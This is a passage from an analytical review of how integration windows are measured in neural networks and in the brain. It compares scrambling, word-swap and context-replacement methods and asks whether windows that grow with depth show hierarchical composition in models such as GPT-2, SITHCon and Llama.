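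Sarkar and Howard attribute this levelling off to the training sequences, which were only 81 letters long, so the network could gain nothing in training from a longer window. They describe the fourth layer's window as nearly the length of a training sequence, but at 113 letters it is longer. The extra length may be partly due to the matrix comparison, since by the calculation above, a layer that averaged 67 letters would also get a window of 113. The joined text could also have contributed, because the filters still contain letters from the previous sequence when a new one begins.

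The exact number matters little, because the result only places the window between 81 and 243 letters. The first layer's window is similarly between 1 and 3 letters. When the blocks are 243 letters long, there are three of them, and one in six random shuffles leaves them in their original order, which raises the correlation. These details are far too small to explain the difference between the two layers.

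An earlier version of the experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on the classification task either. Sarkar and Howard (2024), in *Discrete hierarchy of temporal receptive windows from a deep neural network*, trained SITHCon to predict sequences from a similar language. Shuffling affected the early layers only when the blocks were small, while shuffling larger blocks strongly affected the later layers.

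### Stable blocks and nested responses

The similarity matrices also show how a layer's activity changes over time. In early layers, they look like a fine checkerboard because the outputs change with almost every letter. In deeper layers, they contain large squares of high similarity, which means the outputs stay nearly constant for a while and then change abruptly. These changes seem to line up with the boundaries of words and sentences. Sarkar and Howard conclude that the network divides the input into larger and larger units without any explicit cues to where those units begin.

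The plots make this plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how well the changes match the boundaries. At the lowest level the language does contain a cue, since every 1, 2 or 3 starts a word. All units at the same level have the same length, so a layer that changed its output every nine letters would look the same as one that changed it at the end of each sentence. The experiment therefore can't separate position-yoked windows from structure-yoked ones. Skrill and Norman-Haignere reduced this problem in GPT-2 by testing sentences of several lengths.

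Shuffling nine-letter blocks that start in the middle of a sentence could test whether a layer depends on whole sentences or only on a certain number of letters. If it depends on whole sentences, these blocks should disrupt it more than blocks that match the sentences. Otherwise, both kinds should have about the same effect.

Sarkar and Howard also averaged the input around the times when each unit was most active, to find which inputs it responds to. First-layer units responded to particular letters. Fourth-layer units responded to a particular full sequence, which at lower levels of the language meant responding to three paragraphs and nine sentences. The researchers describe this pattern as compositional.

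However, any unit that prefers one of the nine sequences would show this pattern. Each sequence always contains the same three paragraphs, and each paragraph the same three sentences, so a unit that had memorised the sequence would appear to prefer all of its parts. Training also comes close to requiring such a preference, because the fourth layer has nine outputs and there are nine sequences to label. Testing the network on familiar sentences in new combinations would be more informative. If the network builds sequences out of sentences, the layers that represent sentences should still respond to them normally.

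### Missing controls

Sarkar and Howard say the hierarchy of windows emerged during training, but the paper doesn't report windows for an untrained SITHCon, so it doesn't show that training was necessary. Some of the growth across layers could come from stacking alone, as *Short-term Memory of Deep RNN* (Gallicchio, 2018) found for memory in untrained recurrent networks. But untrained DeepSpeech2 and GPT-2 showed little or no change across layers, so it's hard to guess what an untrained SITHCon would do.

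There is also no control without the nested structure. Such a control can change the interpretation considerably. For example, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* attributes its importance profiles to the architecture because they looked similar for a scrambled story.

Training SITHCon on nine random sequences of 81 letters wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the last few letters would usually be enough to tell them apart. The network might develop short windows just because the task no longer needed long ones. A better control would use sequences whose label depends on two letters far apart, with random letters everywhere else. If the windows grew just as much with depth, the need for distant information would explain the growth without any words or sentences.

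The experiment shows that a trained network can have very different windows in layers with identical time constants, but not whether this comes from the nested language, the long-range task or the architecture.

### New speeds

SITHCon's logarithmic memory also lets it recognise sequences at speeds it wasn't trained on. If the input is three times slower, every event is three times as far back, which shifts the pattern along the time constants by about 12 places. The kernels still detect the pattern, and the network's output doesn't depend on where along the memory they detect it. Jacques and colleagues trained SITHCon to recognise Morse code at one speed, and it remained almost perfect when the signals were up to ten times slower. An ordinary convolutional network fell to chance after a small change of speed.

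Sarkar and Howard built a recurrent version, SITH-RNN, and trained it on the artificial language at a single speed. It classified the sequences perfectly even at 729 times slower, while an ordinary linear recurrent network did worse as soon as the speed changed. The paper measures windows only in SITHCon, but the Boston University dissertation *Representations of ‘what’ and ‘when’ in the brain* (2025) also reports a hierarchy of windows in SITH-RNN.

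If slowing SITHCon's input threefold produces the same outputs three times more slowly, each output must depend on a stretch of input that lasts three times as long. The windows of SITHCon's layers should therefore lengthen as the input slows, as they do in the later layers of DeepSpeech2 but not in auditory cortex. Sarkar and Howard nevertheless cite Sabat and colleagues' ferret recordings in support of their model, because its filters have fixed time constants. That comparison works if the recorded neurons correspond to the filters, but the windows in the scrambling experiment come from the layers' outputs.

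## How the procedures compare and where they go wrong

Word swaps, context replacement, the two-context test and block scrambling all measure how far an input's influence reaches, but they can give different window lengths for the same unit. Applying them to a unit whose true window is known shows how large the differences are and where they come from.

### One unit, four answers

Suppose each word has an independent random number, and a unit's response is the average of the last 12 numbers.

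- **Word swap.** The swapped word is in the average at its own position and the next 11. The response changes by the same amount at each of these positions and then not at all, so the effect covers 12 positions.
- **Two contexts.** A segment of L words supplies at most L of the 12 numbers, and unrelated neighbours supply the rest. The highest correlation is L/12, which reaches the 0.75 threshold used by Keshishian and colleagues at L = 9.
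- **Context replacement.** After n shared words, 12−n old words are left in the average. The typical size of the difference grows with the square root of that number, so it halves when 3 of the 12 are left, after about 9 shared words.
- **Block scrambling.** At the pth word of a block, p of the 12 numbers are the same as in the intact text, so the correlation is p/12. Its mean over a block of up to 12 words is (1 + 2 + … + L)/12L = (L+1)/24, which is 0.5 at L = 11.

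Two of the procedures agree on 9, but only by coincidence. They stop agreeing if the unit still averages 12 words but these lie elsewhere:

| Procedure | The last 12 words | 12 words, ending 5 words back | 6 earlier words, the current one and 5 later ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word swap | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two contexts | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Context replacement | about 9 | about 14 | about 4 |
| Block scrambling | 11 | 21 | 6 |

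The word swap and the two-context test depend on how many words the unit uses, provided the experimenter checks all delays and both directions. Context replacement also includes any delay before the unit uses a word. For block scrambling, the mean correlation is 1 − m/L once the blocks are long enough, where L is the block length and m is the average distance between the response and the words it depends on. The correlation reaches 0.5 at L = 2m, so the estimated window is twice the average distance, and a delay of 5 words adds 10 words to it.

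Sabat and colleagues also distinguish a neuron's integration window from its delay, since two neurons with equal windows can respond with different delays. The distinction matters less in ferret auditory cortex, where the delays were close to the shortest possible for the measured windows. It could matter a great deal in networks, which can have units that ignore the current word and respond to earlier ones.

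These numbers also depend on the inputs being independent. If every word in a segment had the same number, as in a steady sound, the two-context test would give the original unit a window of about 6.6 instead of 9. The shared segment would contribute one large, consistent amount to the average, while the two neighbours would partly cancel each other. Real speech is between these two cases, because the sound at one moment resembles the sound just before it.

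### Choices that change the window

The threshold matters most when windows have different shapes. Compare the averaging unit with a linear integrator that keeps 90% of its state at every word, both measured with the two-context test. The last row uses the definition from the brain experiments, the shortest interval that contains 75% of the window's weight:

| Definition | Average of the last 12 words | Integrator that keeps 90% |
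| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation reaches 0.75 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Correlation reaches 0.98 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| 75% of the weight | 9 | 13.2 |

The averaging unit has the longer window by the first definition and the shorter one by the other two, so the choice of threshold can change which of two units has the longer window. Keshishian and colleagues found that their results held at other thresholds, which suggests that the order of their layers didn't depend on this choice. When a study reports only one threshold, readers can't tell whether another would have changed the order.

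The half-maximum block length still depends on a chosen threshold, although *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* calls it "parameter-free". If the required correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the averaging unit's scrambling window would double from 11 to 22 words.

A fitted curve uses all segment durations together but adds assumptions about the window's shape. Sabat and colleagues fit a smooth window with a single peak, using a method from the 2022 human study by Norman-Haignere and colleagues. Simulations in that earlier study had shown that the method recovers known windows at many noise levels. A window with two peaks would make the cross-context correlation oscillate, which Sabat and colleagues didn't see in their neurons. In a network, the single-peak assumption needs checking, because a transformer unit might attend to the current word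 and the start of the sentence but to little in between.

Chien and colleagues fitted their LSTM's units with a curve that assumes the difference falls during the shared passage. They left out 15 of the 650 units, one because the fit was poor and 14 because the difference was absent before the passage began or grew after it began. But a growing difference can be real. For example, a unit might store something about the subject of a sentence and use it only when the verb arrives.

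The set of block lengths limits how precise any window can be, as it did for Lerner and colleagues' labels. The film data behind *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* have the same limit because they came from an intact film and only two scrambled versions, one with pieces of 0.5 to 1.6 seconds and the other with pieces of 7.1 to 22.3 seconds. *The neural processing of hierarchical structure in music and speech* describes a version that cuts music into measures, phrases and sections. These divisions suit the material, but a measure can last one second or four, so windows from different pieces of music are hard to compare.

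The response measure can change the result even when the recordings are the same. After a context change, the difference in the averaging unit's activity takes about 9 shared words to halve, but the pattern correlation across a layer of such units reaches 0.5 after 6. Comparing similarity matrices, as Sarkar and Howard did, raises the scrambling window from 11 words to about 19. Keshishian and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the recogniser's letter probabilities because the raw probabilities are close to zero most of the time, so a few moments could have dominated the correlation.

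The starting point of the measurement also matters. Meng and colleagues measured influence from the output of the speech models' convolutional layers rather than from the raw sound. This isolates the transformer layers but leaves out the context that the convolutions had already mixed in.

### What to put in place of the original input

Natural text from elsewhere is the most ordinary replacement for an earlier context. If the experimenter instead shuffles a 12-word context, the averaging unit at first shows no difference, because its average still contains the same 12 words. The difference is typically largest after 6 shared words and disappears after 12, so a half-maximum measured from the start of the passage would be meaningless.

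Random words would change the average immediately, but they would also be unlike anything in the training text. If a network responds to them unusually, the measured window may not apply to ordinary text.

Replacing a single word raises a similar problem. Skrill and Norman-Haignere used likely substitutes for their main curves, which keeps the sentence natural. But a likely substitute often has the same part of speech and grammatical number as the original, so changing "doctor" to "lawyer" would hardly affect a unit that tracks whether the subject is singular. An arbitrary word would affect more units, including those that respond to surprise. In the sentence-boundary test, likely and less likely words gave similar results, so the choice probably matters little there. It could matter more for a few specialised units than for a median over 768 of them.

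Keeping punctuation in the text makes it harder to tell whether a network responds to the sentence or to the punctuation mark. In Liu and Ding's test, removing a single mark nearly erased the boundary effect. Removing punctuation avoids this problem, but it makes the text unlike most of what the network learned from, so the measured window is less realistic.

Windows are also measured in different units. Twelve words might be 12 tokens or 20, depending on how the network splits them. Twelve words lasted about 8 seconds in the story that Lerner and colleagues used, but might last 4 in faster speech. Chien and colleagues add that distance in words isn't the same as grammatical distance. Changing a comma to a full stop doesn't change the word count, but it greatly changes how the text before it relates to the text after it.

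### Errors and how to notice them

**Unnatural input.** Scrambling may change how the network processes its input. A large drop in performance is one sign of this, so it helps to report word error rate or perplexity on the altered input. A more direct check is to measure the integration windows with both natural and random surroundings. The type of surroundings made little difference to the windows in DeepSpeech2 or in ferret auditory cortex.

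**Joins between segments.** Cutting a sound in the middle can produce a click, so experimenters blend neighbouring segments. In the ferret experiments with implanted arrays, each blend lasted about 16 milliseconds. This affected only about 3% of a 500-millisecond segment but all of the shortest segments, which were also about 16 milliseconds long. Sabat and colleagues included the blending in the model they fitted, which accounts for the mixed sound but not for any unusual reaction to the transition.

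A cut in the middle of a phrase can disturb a network even though text has no clicks. If a unit reacts for several words to any ungrammatical transition but otherwise ignores context, block scrambling would give it a long window. In that case, the unit's responses to two scrambled versions match each other better than either matches its response to the intact text, because the unit reacts to the join rather than the words before it. A two-context test with only random surroundings could miss this reaction altogether, since both contexts contain joins.

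**The window's length depends on how it is defined.** The illustrative curve for GPT-2's late layers, 0.25·(d+1)^(−0.512) + 0.75·e^(−0.7d), falls to half its maximum just after one word, but 75% of its weight over 600 words falls within about the first 310. If the same curve continued for 6,000 words, the 75% window would be about 3,250 words. This window has no fixed length because the power-law term decays with an exponent below 1 (0.512), so the total weight keeps growing as the text gets longer. Both measures are correct, but either one alone describes the curve badly. Plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes shows the problem.

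Weak influence from the distant past may also explain an apparent disagreement about auditory cortex. According to *A sparse code for natural sound context in auditory cortex*, linear models of neurons there typically give windows of 50 to 100 milliseconds, but analyses without such a model have found effects of sounds more than a second earlier. Sabat and colleagues accept that these effects exist but conclude that together they are small compared with the effects of sound inside the window. If sounds from more than a second ago account for 2% of a response's variance, they lower the cross-context correlation only to about 98% of its ceiling. A sensitive test could detect an effect that small, but the measured window would not include it.

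**Dividing by the response to the current word** can make two units look different even when an earlier word affects them equally. Suppose swapping the word five positions back changes both units by 0.1. Swapping the current word changes the first unit by 0.2 and the second by 1.0, because a residual connection carries the current word straight into the second. After the division, the value at distance 5 is 0.5 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second.

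The untrained GPT-2 is the extreme case, with a curve that spikes at the current word and is flat everywhere else. If the flat part is less than half the height of the spike, a half-maximum rule gives a window of about one word, even though the network responds to every word in the input. Dividing by the change at distance 1, or also reporting the undivided values, reveals the error.

**A single figure for a layer can hide a few units with long windows.** Suppose 90 of a layer's 100 units respond only to the current word, while the other 10 keep the earlier context for 50 words. The median window is one word. If all the units vary equally, the pattern correlation across the layer is already about 0.9 at the first shared word, so this measure hides the 10 units too. If those 10 have ten times the variance of the others, the correlation starts at about 0.47, and the layer's window looks much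 longer even though no unit's window has changed. Plotting the distribution of windows across units avoids both errors. Skrill and Norman-Haignere note that they didn't study how units within a layer differ, and that some may specialise in particular linguistic structures.

Selecting units can have a similar effect. Sabat and colleagues analysed only neurons and small groups of neurons with reliable responses, which is necessary with noisy data. But in their recordings, responses with longer windows tended to have lower noise ceilings (correlation −0.32), so a reliability cut-off may remove long-window responses more often than short-window ones.

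A word swap changes one word and keeps the rest, so it can miss a dependence on context when the remaining words can stand in for the one replaced. Suppose a unit is active whenever at least one of the last 12 words is French. In a French text, replacing any single word with an English one makes no difference, so the unit appears not to depend on the text at all. Replacing the whole context with English reveals the dependence. Meng and colleagues raise this problem for speech and truncate long stretches instead of removing single frames, because neighbouring frames contain much of the same information. If a large replacement has a much greater effect than expected from the single swaps, words are probably standing in for one another.

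**Windows that extend in both directions.** In a bidirectional network, changing a word can also change the responses at earlier positions, which is the sign that the window extends in both directions. An experimenter who records only later responses may miss half of the window. Context replacement has a subtler version of this problem. The two responses start to align before the shared passage begins, which shortens the measured window from about 9 words to about 4 (last column of the first table).

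A recording of fixed length contains fewer long segments than short ones, so the correlations for long segments are less certain. For a correlation of 0.75, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.15 with 9 segments and 0.006 with 6,184. Taking the highest correlation over many time lags makes the problem worse, because it tends to select lags where error has raised the correlation. The effect is harmless with thousands of segments, but with nine it could make a window look shorter than it is.

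### The experiments side by side

"Control" in this table includes any comparison that helps to rule out another explanation.

| Experiment and system | Manipulation | Response measure | Definition of the window | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lerner and colleagues, human cortex | Block scrambling of a story | Correlation between listeners | Finest scrambling with reliable responses | Backward speech, artificial curves |
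| Chien and Honey, human cortex | Context replacement | Pattern correlation between groups | Time at which a fitted curve reaches half its maximum | Simulated attention model without memory |
| Norman-Haignere and colleagues, human auditory cortex | Two contexts | Cross-context correlation, compared with a noise ceiling | Interval with 75% of the fitted weight | Repeated sequences, simulated responses |
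| Sabat and colleagues, ferret auditory cortex | Two contexts | Cross-context correlation, compared with a noise ceiling | Interval with 75% of the fitted weight | Repeated sequences, natural surroundings |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, LSTM | Truncation, shuffling and replacement of distant text | Prediction score | Context length beyond which the score barely improves | Several network settings |
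| Chien and colleagues, LSTMs | Context replacement | Absolute difference per unit, correlation per layer | Words until a unit's difference falls to about half | Other texts and split points, but no untrained network |
| Keshishian and colleagues, DeepSpeech2 | Two contexts | Highest cross-context correlation per unit | Segment duration at a correlation of 0.75 | Untrained network, natural surroundings |
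| Meng and colleagues, speech transformers | Truncation and tiny changes | Distance between vectors, phoneme errors, derivatives | Length at which the output stops changing; separate contextualization score | Untrained transformer |
| Skrill and Norman-Haignere, GPT-2, LLaMA and RoBERTa | Word swap | Absolute change per unit, divided by the change at distance 0 | Fitted exponential and power law, with no single length | Untrained GPT-2 |
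| Liu and Ding, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 | Deletion, shuffling or replacement of earlier text | Difference between next-word probabilities | Change with the length of intact text, with no single length | Untrained GPT-2 |
| Sarkar and Howard, SITHCon | Block scrambling of an artificial language | Correlation between similarity matrices | Block length at half the maximum | No untrained network |

The most useful missing experiment would apply all four manipulations to one network, using the same texts and units. Researchers could then see how much of the difference between published windows comes from the networks and how much from the procedures.

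### What a sound report should state

- What the network received, including the length of the text or sound, punctuation, how words became tokens, and any blending at joins.
- What replaced the original input, and how well the network still performed on the altered input.
- Whether the response measure describes single units or a whole layer, and what the researchers divided it by.
- The full curve and the window at more than one threshold, in clearly stated units of length.
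- The spread across units, with the number of excluded units and the reasons for excluding them.
- Whether later input could affect the response, and whether the measurement allowed for delays.
- The same measurements on an untrained control and, if possible, on several networks trained from different random weights.

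## Whether growing windows show hierarchical composition

A long integration window means that many words can change a response. Hierarchical composition is a claim about how those words are combined. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, give the standard formal version:

meaning(phrase) = φ(meaning(left part), meaning(right part))

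φ is a rule for combining two parts, and it applies again when the phrase becomes part of a clause. The meaning of the phrase comes only from its own parts, so the surrounding words shouldn't affect it. To tell a house boat from a boat house, φ also has to take account of which part comes first. The length of a window tells us about neither of these properties.

### Windows that grow without composition

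Suppose each word has a number, and each unit in the first layer averages the numbers of a word and its two neighbours. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on. The windows are then 3, 5, 7 and 9 words long:

| Layer | Window | Relative weights of the words | Standard deviation, in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1.2 |
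| 3 | 7 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1 | 1.6 |

The weights are symmetric, so reversing the words inside a window doesn't change the response at its center. The first layer gives the same response at "bites" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The fourth layer likewise gives the same response to nine words in either forward or reverse order.

Other rearrangements change the response, because words in the middle have more weight. But each word still contributes separately. If "not" has the number 5, it adds 5 times the weight of its position, whether the next word is "happy" or "sad". A scrambling experiment would show a clear layer gradient in this network, even though no layer combines two words into something new.

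The standard deviations grow more slowly than the windows, following the square-root growth that Luo and colleagues derived for convolutional networks. They also showed that the weights don't have to be equal. With random weights, an input's influence averages to zero, but its variance follows the same bell shape and spreads in the same way. In their simulations, the width grew roughly as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

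Some current language models contain layers much like these averages. These models alternate ordinary attention layers with sliding-window layers, which attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* shows that before training, a sliding-window layer roughly computes a plain average over its window. With a 64-token window, the outputs at two neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms.

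In a stack of only sliding-window layers, each layer would reach further than the one before, like the averages. With windows of 128 tokens, the first layer reaches 128 tokens and the fourth reaches 509. An ordinary attention layer in between removes this limit. In a model that starts with a sliding-window layer, the first layer has a short window by design and later layers can have long ones, so part of any measured gradient would come from the architecture. Not every hybrid has such a sharp limit; Kimi K3, for instance, uses gated linear layers instead of sliding windows.

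### What the window experiments can rule out

The untrained controls are good evidence against the explanation suggested by the averaging example. In GPT-2 and DeepSpeech2, windows hardly differed between most layers before training but differed a lot afterwards, so stacking alone can't explain the differences across layers in the trained networks. The networks learned to use more context in some layers than in others.

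But the networks may have learned only to gather more context. Luo and colleagues found that training also widened the effective receptive field of a network that labels the parts of street scenes. Its units could depend on 505 pixels in each direction, but their effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and nearly 150 after. A task that needs wide context can produce wide windows, whatever the network does with the information. Simply collecting topic words would help a language model with prediction.

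Windows that follow boundaries are harder to explain this way. A fixed average doesn't depend on where a sentence ends, but the late layers of GPT-2 lose part of a word's influence there, and most units in the LSTM lose nearly all of it. This rules out a fixed average, but not an average that restarts at every boundary, which an LSTM could compute by lowering its forget gates at each full stop. Such a unit would group words by sentence, but its response at the end of the sentence would still be the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

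The same objection applies to the stable blocks of activity in the network trained on an artificial language, since grouping alone could produce them.

The evidence against composition is also incomplete. GPT-2 showed no larger drop at paragraph boundaries than at other sentence boundaries, but it could still combine words into sentences without combining sentences into paragraphs, which would be a hierarchy with fewer levels. A small drop at the end of a phrase and a larger one at the end of the sentence, in the same text, would be evidence for nesting.

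The shuffled-word control in the LSTM provides little evidence about phrases, because most units whose timescales it left unchanged respond only to the last few words. The untrained speech transformer is also weak evidence against composition because, although its contextualization score rose with depth, its influence curve stayed narrow.

None of these experiments varies how words are combined while keeping the window the same. Some other tests come closer.

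### Does a phrase keep its representation in a new sentence?

If a network builds phrases from their parts, the representation of "red apples" should be about the same in any sentence. To measure this, Murty and colleagues ran a sentence through a transformer and added up the final vectors of the words in a span, such as "red apples". Then they ran it again with a mask that stopped those words from attending to anything outside the span. The cosine distance between the two sums measures how much the rest of the sentence changed the span's representation.

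They calculated this distance for every span in the sentence and searched for a way of splitting the sentence into nested pairs that kept the distances small. The result is a tree, such as "red apples" inside "red apples are delicious". To measure how tree-like the network is, they compared this tree with random ones:

tree score = average total distance for random trees − total distance for the tree found

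The comparison matters because a network that ignored context completely would have a distance of zero for every span, so all trees would fit it equally well and its score would be zero.

Murty and colleagues trained eight small transformers to turn an input into a structured output. One dataset paired artificial English sentences with logical formulas, the second had nested operations on lists, and the third had questions about US geography. The part of the network that reads the input had two, four or six layers. The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight networks. On the sentences and the list operations, the trees also became more like the correct ones.

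When networks were trained on masked words, however, which is closer to how language models learn, only some became more tree-like, and none developed trees closer to the correct ones. Murty and colleagues note that these networks had little training data, so the result may not hold for models trained on billions of words. Still, the clearest evidence for trees comes from tasks whose correct answers depend directly on the structure of the input.

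The tree score also seems to reflect how well a network handles new combinations of familiar parts. The researchers tested four-layer networks on such combinations at many points during training. On both datasets they used for this test, performance correlated better with the tree score than with accuracy on ordinary examples.

Even so, a high score shows which words the network groups together but not how it combines them, so φ could be just an average. Suppose a network averages the words within each phrase and ignores everything outside it. Masking the rest of the sentence doesn't change a phrase's representation, but it does change the representation of a span that cuts across two phrases. The network therefore gets a high tree score, even though the order of words within a phrase has no effect.

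The researchers also started the mask at whichever layer gave the most accurate trees. Words could still take in outside context before that layer, so the "context-free" vectors weren't always free of context, and the agreement with the correct trees is probably somewhat too high.

In another test, similar to a word swap, Murty and colleagues added a little noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. They compared noise added to a word in the same phrase as the measured word with noise added to a word outside the phrase, at the same distance. In six of the eight networks, noise inside the phrase had the larger effect. When they drew the phrases from random trees, the two effects were similar.

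A fixed window can't explain this result, because the distance is equal. But the phrases came from trees that the method itself found, and the method had already selected spans that depend little on outside words. Part of the difference therefore follows from how the phrases were chosen. Using phrases marked by linguists would avoid this problem.

### How much word order helps prediction

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, asked which properties of distant text help a language model predict. Khandelwal and colleagues had tested their LSTM on altered text that was unlike its training text. O'Connor and Andreas avoided this mismatch by training a new model with the GPT-2 architecture for each kind of altered context.

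They gave each model 512 tokens of altered text followed by normal text, and measured how much of the benefit of the extra context disappeared:

share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with intact context) / (loss without the extra context − loss with intact context)

For example, if the loss is 3.00 without the extra context, 2.96 with it and 2.98 with its words shuffled, then shuffling removes half the benefit.

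| Change to the distant text | Share lost, first 256 tokens after it | Share lost, next 256 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words shuffled within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Groups of three shuffled within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Sentences shuffled | 17% | 14% |
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Replaced with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% of the benefit for the nearer tokens. Keeping only the nouns removed 20%. So who did what to whom in the distant text seems to matter less for prediction than which things the text mentions. Topic alone isn't enough, however, because earlier text from the same document was a poor substitute.

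The paper's summary reports a loss below 15% from shuffling words within sentences, but the detailed results are more mixed. Fully shuffling the words of each sentence caused a 55% loss for the farther tokens. Word order therefore accounts for a substantial share of the benefit of added context, but that benefit is small. Extending the context from about 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so losing half of that would raise perplexity by about 2%.

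These results are weak evidence against composition. The text just before most of the predicted words was intact, and O'Connor and Andreas point out that they didn't test how models handle grammar within the current sentence. A model might compose every sentence correctly as it reads and later need only the topic. The experiment does show that long context can be useful without much composition, so a need for long context doesn't explain why a network would learn to compose.

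### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Within one pass through a transformer, a step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. So a network that builds phrases, then clauses, then sentences should use more layers for more deeply nested inputs.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for hierarchical composition in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families of large language models. Most of their experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a few school maths problems. They skipped one layer for all tokens up to some point, then measured how much the other layers' outputs changed at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often had a large effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers at the very top.

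The second half of the layers still affected the prediction of the next word. When Csordás and colleagues converted each layer's vectors directly into predictions, those predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token, without producing results for other computations to use.

They also tested whether harder questions use later layers, by calculating the average layer number weighted by importance:

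depth score = sum of (layer number × importance) / sum of importance

If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to connect, as in finding a person's country and then that country's capital.

If the GPT-2 that Skrill and Norman-Haignere studied works the same way, later computations make little use of the results from its late layers. Those layers then wouldn't be assembling parts for a still larger unit, even though their windows keep lengthening. They could be using more context to choose the next word. However, nobody has measured both window length and how much later computations use each layer's results in the same model, and a 12-layer network may use its layers differently from a much deeper one.

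These tests also used maths problems and chains of facts rather than phrases. Combining "red" with "apples" may take only a layer or two, so a model could finish composing a sentence in the first half of its layers without these tests detecting it. Csordás and colleagues did find that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The transformer design therefore allows models to build up results across layers, even if large language models seem to do little of this.

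### Swapped words in the language network

Composition in the brain may depend less on exact word order than the formal definition suggests. Mollica and colleagues scrambled 12-word sentences by swapping neighbouring words one, three, five or seven times. After seven swaps, the longest stretch that still made sense averaged less than five words, yet the brain's language regions responded as strongly as they did to intact sentences.

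In another condition, the researchers rearranged the sentences so that words that belong together were far apart. The response then fell to the level for a list of unrelated words. To measure how well nearby words fit together, they used pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(word 1 and word 2 together) / (P(word 1) · P(word 2))]

The value is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. Within any four neighbouring words, it stayed about as high after seven swaps as in normal sentences.

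Mollica and colleagues conclude that these regions mainly combine words, and can do so even when the words are in the wrong order. A reader who sees "apple tasty" can still work out that the apple is tasty. This is composition in a weaker sense than φ, because the meanings of the words help determine how they fit together.

The experiment measured the strength of the response, not what it represented. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would presumably both produce a strong response, even in a region that represents them differently. The result therefore doesn't show that the regions ignore order. They might also respond to associations between words without combining them. A list such as "doctor nurse hospital patient" would help test this, because its words often occur together but don't form a phrase.

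The main lesson for window experiments is that the type of scrambling matters. A few local swaps keep related words close together, while shuffling a whole story separates them. A region may stop responding reliably to a shuffled story because the words it would normally combine are too far apart, and their exact order may matter much less.

### Matching layers to the timing of brain responses

Some researchers compare language models with the brain by testing whether later layers match later brain activity. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes in epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They ran the same words through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and used each layer's vector for a word to predict an electrode's activity at times from two seconds before the word began to two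 seconds after. For each layer, they noted the time at which the prediction was best.

In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, later layers had later peaks. For words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, the correlation between layer number and delay was 0.85 in this region, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. The last two regions are farther from auditory cortex. The peaks had no clear order in the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, which is closer to auditory cortex.

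In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (December 2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared 22 models with the brain activity of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. They recorded this activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best matched the brain activity was 0.99. The correlation also appeared in models without standard attention, such as Mamba, but not in untrained models.

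The match depended on the model's size and on how much context it had. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44, which wasn't statistically significant, to 0.96. When Raugel and colleagues gave a Llama model only one word at a time, the correlation was 0.19, also not significant. With 1,000 words of context, it was 0.93, although most of the increase came within the first 50 words.

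Goldstein and colleagues describe their result as a correlation between a model's depth and the brain's temporal receptive window. But the time of a response is different from the length of its window. Suppose one group of neurons responds to the current word alone, 400 ms after it begins, while another responds after 100 ms to the average of the last ten words. The first group responds later but has the shorter window, so ordering the groups by response time would put their windows in the wrong order.

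Neither team changed the story to see how far back a change still affected the brain's response. Both teams found the time at which the response best matched each layer, and ordered the layers by position in the network, not by measured window length. A listener whose brain regions all had the same window could still show the same order of peaks if information took time to pass between regions.

High correlations across 48 layers, or nine, are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the layers aren't independent. Each layer adds only a little to the vectors it receives, so neighbouring layers resemble each other. If the first layers best match early activity and the last ones best match late activity, the layers between them will probably best match activity somewhere in the middle.

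The order could also come from the next word. If the later layers mostly represent the likely next word, as the results from Llama suggest, their vectors might fit brain activity best a few hundred milliseconds later, when the listener begins to hear that word. Raugel and colleagues found a similar order for the most and the least predictable words. This makes predictability an unlikely explanation, but they sorted the words by the predictability of the current word, not the next one. Comparing words followed by short and long pauses would be a better test, because a peak caused by the next word should come later after a longer pause.

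The effect of context length in Raugel and colleagues' study is more relevant to windows. When the model received only one word, no layer could have a window longer than one word, and the order was absent. So the order seems to need layers that draw on earlier words. This result still concerns the model's context, since the listeners always heard the whole story. It also doesn't show that the layers compose anything, because later layers would also differ from earlier ones if they only added up words from farther back.

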